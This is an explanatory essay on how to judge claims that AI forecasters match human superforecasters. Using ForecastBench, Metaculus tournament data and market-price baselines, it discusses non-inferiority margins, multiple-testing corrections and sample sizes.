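### Copying the market price

On market questions, ForecastBench shows every forecaster the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. A price of 36 cents on a contract that pays a dollar corresponds to a probability of about 36%. A program could submit that probability without using any judgment, so copying the price is a better stand-in for a placebo than answering 50%.

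*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well such a program would do on ForecastBench's published index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster or strategy | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Copying the price that forecasters saw | 70.9 |
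| ForecastBench's own baseline models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |

Superforecasters lead guessing by about 26 index points but lead copying the price by less than 5. A non-inferiority margin of 5 points would therefore let a program that copies the price pass as non-inferior to superforecasters, even though the margin is small compared with their lead over guessing.

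Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries was more or less accurate than the market. After a false-discovery correction, 442 were significantly less accurate and none was significantly more accurate. Without the correction, two entries beat the market. Cassi's squared error was 0.0220 lower than the market's (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 lower (p = 0.017). To survive the correction on its own, the best of 527 entries would need a p-value below about 0.0001.

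Dominus overstates the failure of the 442 entries by describing them as scoring worse than "the price they were handed". The test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was newer and more accurate than the price the forecasters saw. Copying the older price would give an error about 0.008 higher than copying the newer one. In a comparison with the older price, without a significance test, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than copying it.

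Finding no significant winners after correcting for 527 tests doesn't show that nobody beats the market. Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for Cassi and the superforecasters because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. This argument holds for the superforecasters, who are the benchmark's fixed reference group, but it is weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out for its high score. The August test included the forecasts that had earned Cassi that score, so it wasn't a test on new data.

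The human evidence is limited. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered 90 market questions once, and 57 of those had resolved by August 2026. AI entries had answered as many as 3,076 resolved market questions, none of them among the 57. Dominus used the market's certainty to check whether the humans had been given easier or harder questions and found that the mix made almost no difference, but the human sample is still small.

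In the published figures, Cassi's error was 0.0047 lower than the superforecasters'. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.029 lower to 0.020 higher. The superforecasters' advantage over the market was 0.0173, so the data don't rule out that Cassi is worse than them by more than that advantage. The lower end of the interval for the advantage is only 0.0016, so a non-inferiority margin based on it would be very small.

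If researchers took 0.0173 at face value and required an AI to keep half of it, they would need about 480 resolved human forecasts on market questions for 80% power, even if they knew the AI's score exactly. That is more than eight times as many as they have. They could use fewer if people and AI answered the same questions in the same weeks.

A margin for ForecastBench should also be in squared error relative to the market, which would keep its meaning, rather than in index points, whose scale shifts. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, and the pool became harder.

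People set the market price by trading on their opinions, so copying it isn't quite like a placebo. An AI that matches the market has matched a human crowd, but it may have done so by reading the crowd's answer. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed "about right". Dominus notes that a forecast's similarity to a price doesn't show how the forecaster reached the number.

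*Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test in which an AI tied with the market at forecasting US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. The Fed decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covered only about 14 decisions. Either the small sample or the AI's reliance on market prices could have produced the tie.

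### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which ten professional forecasters and the AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports on the spring 2026 tournament, in which the professionals answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. Metaculus used the other questions to choose the ten best bots, then compared their combined forecast with the professionals' combined forecast on the 99. Because the selection and the comparison used different questions, luck in the selection could not inflate the bots' results in the comparison.

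The head-to-head score is zero if the teams do equally well and negative if the bots do worse. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave that outcome 76% and the professionals gave it 80%, the score is 100 × ln(0.76/0.80), or about −5.

Wilson (December 2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals beat the bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval of about −6.6 to +6.1 for the bots' score minus the professionals'.

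Metaculus's published intervals for the earlier seasons can be used to set a margin. In the four seasons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by an average of about 15 points, weighting each season by its precision, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 20. The bots in those seasons can stand in for a placebo because they were known to be weaker, so the low end of 10 points can serve as M1. Requiring new bots to have closed at least half of that gap gives a margin of 5 points.

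| Season | Bots minus professionals | 95% interval | Equivalence at 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Undecided |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 | Undecided |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Ruled out |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Ruled out |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 | Shown |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6.1 | Undecided |

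Someone who treated a non-significant difference as parity would have declared parity at the end of 2024, when the bots were 8.9 points behind, and withdrawn the claim a season later. The equivalence test avoids that mistake. In 2026, the bots pass it in spring but not in summer, although the gap was smaller in summer, because the summer scores were less precise. Even the more lenient 90% interval for summer, from about −5.6 to +5.0, extends beyond −5. Assuming the summer tournament had about as many shared questions as the spring one, it would have needed roughly 350 for 80% power at this margin.

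Combining the two 2026 seasons gives a deficit of about 1 point, with an interval from about −4.1 to +2.1, which is inside the margin. This is the best evidence in any of these tournaments that AI systems forecast about as well as top human forecasters. However, the calculation pools two different sets of bots and questions, and its margin was chosen after the results were known. Metaculus could fix the second problem by publishing a margin before its next season.

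Metaculus warned that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie". The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, which would be unlikely if the teams were equally likely to win each one, but many of the bots' wins were by larger amounts. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) and ahead on numerical ones (+3.47). Metaculus cautions that the numbers of questions are small. Still, the overall average may not apply to a user who only has yes-or-no questions.

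Metaculus notes that human forecasters, including professionals, use language models, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. The tournament may therefore partly compare AI with people who have AI help. This is the right comparison for an organisation whose forecasters already work that way, but it makes the two sides more alike, so a finding of equivalence is weaker evidence about what people could do unaided.

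### A median, a team, an individual or a price

The human side was different in each of these comparisons, and so was the AI side.

| Comparison | Human reference | How the people worked | AI side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Median of tournament participants | Anyone could join, and early forecasts counted | Median of 12 models |
| ForecastBench | Median of 39 superforecasters | Largely alone, once, in July 2024, with the price shown | Separate entries, with the best drawing most attention |
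| Dominus | Market price | Traders who could keep updating | Each of 527 entries |
| Metaculus teams | Combined forecast of ten professionals | Same questions and season as the bots | Combined forecast of the ten best bots |
| Metaculus individuals | Each professional separately | Same as for the team | Each bot separately |

Combining forecasts usually cancels some individual errors, so a team of people or bots is harder to beat than most of its members. In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams eventually did worse because they included weaker bots, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The claim that "AI matches professional forecasters" therefore applies to a selected team of systems, and a customer who buys one bot shouldn't expect the same result.

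The professionals had a clearer lead in the individual rankings. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer, when professionals took six of the top ten places. These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison because luck has more chances to affect them.

A ranking among individuals also depends on who else enters. One of Metaculus' own bots, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished 33rd in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open competition for people and bots. Metaculus reports that this put it in the top 3% of 1,130 entrants. But 33rd place is below the middle of the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. The two comparisons differ because the first includes casual participants and the second is limited to committed ones.

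The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, nevertheless describes such successes as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests. Three months later, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", citing ForecastBench and the Cup. The Forecasting Research Institute had claimed less, and its test had not established even equality.

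Claims that people beat the market need the same scrutiny. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its superforecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won an undecided race in Alaska. About 40% of that lead came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the Democratic winner a 52% chance and the market gave 43%. They were also more confident than the market about the Democrats who won in Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. A single correct judgment that Democrats would do well nationally could explain most of the lead, so the 16 races are much weaker evidence than 16 unrelated questions would be.
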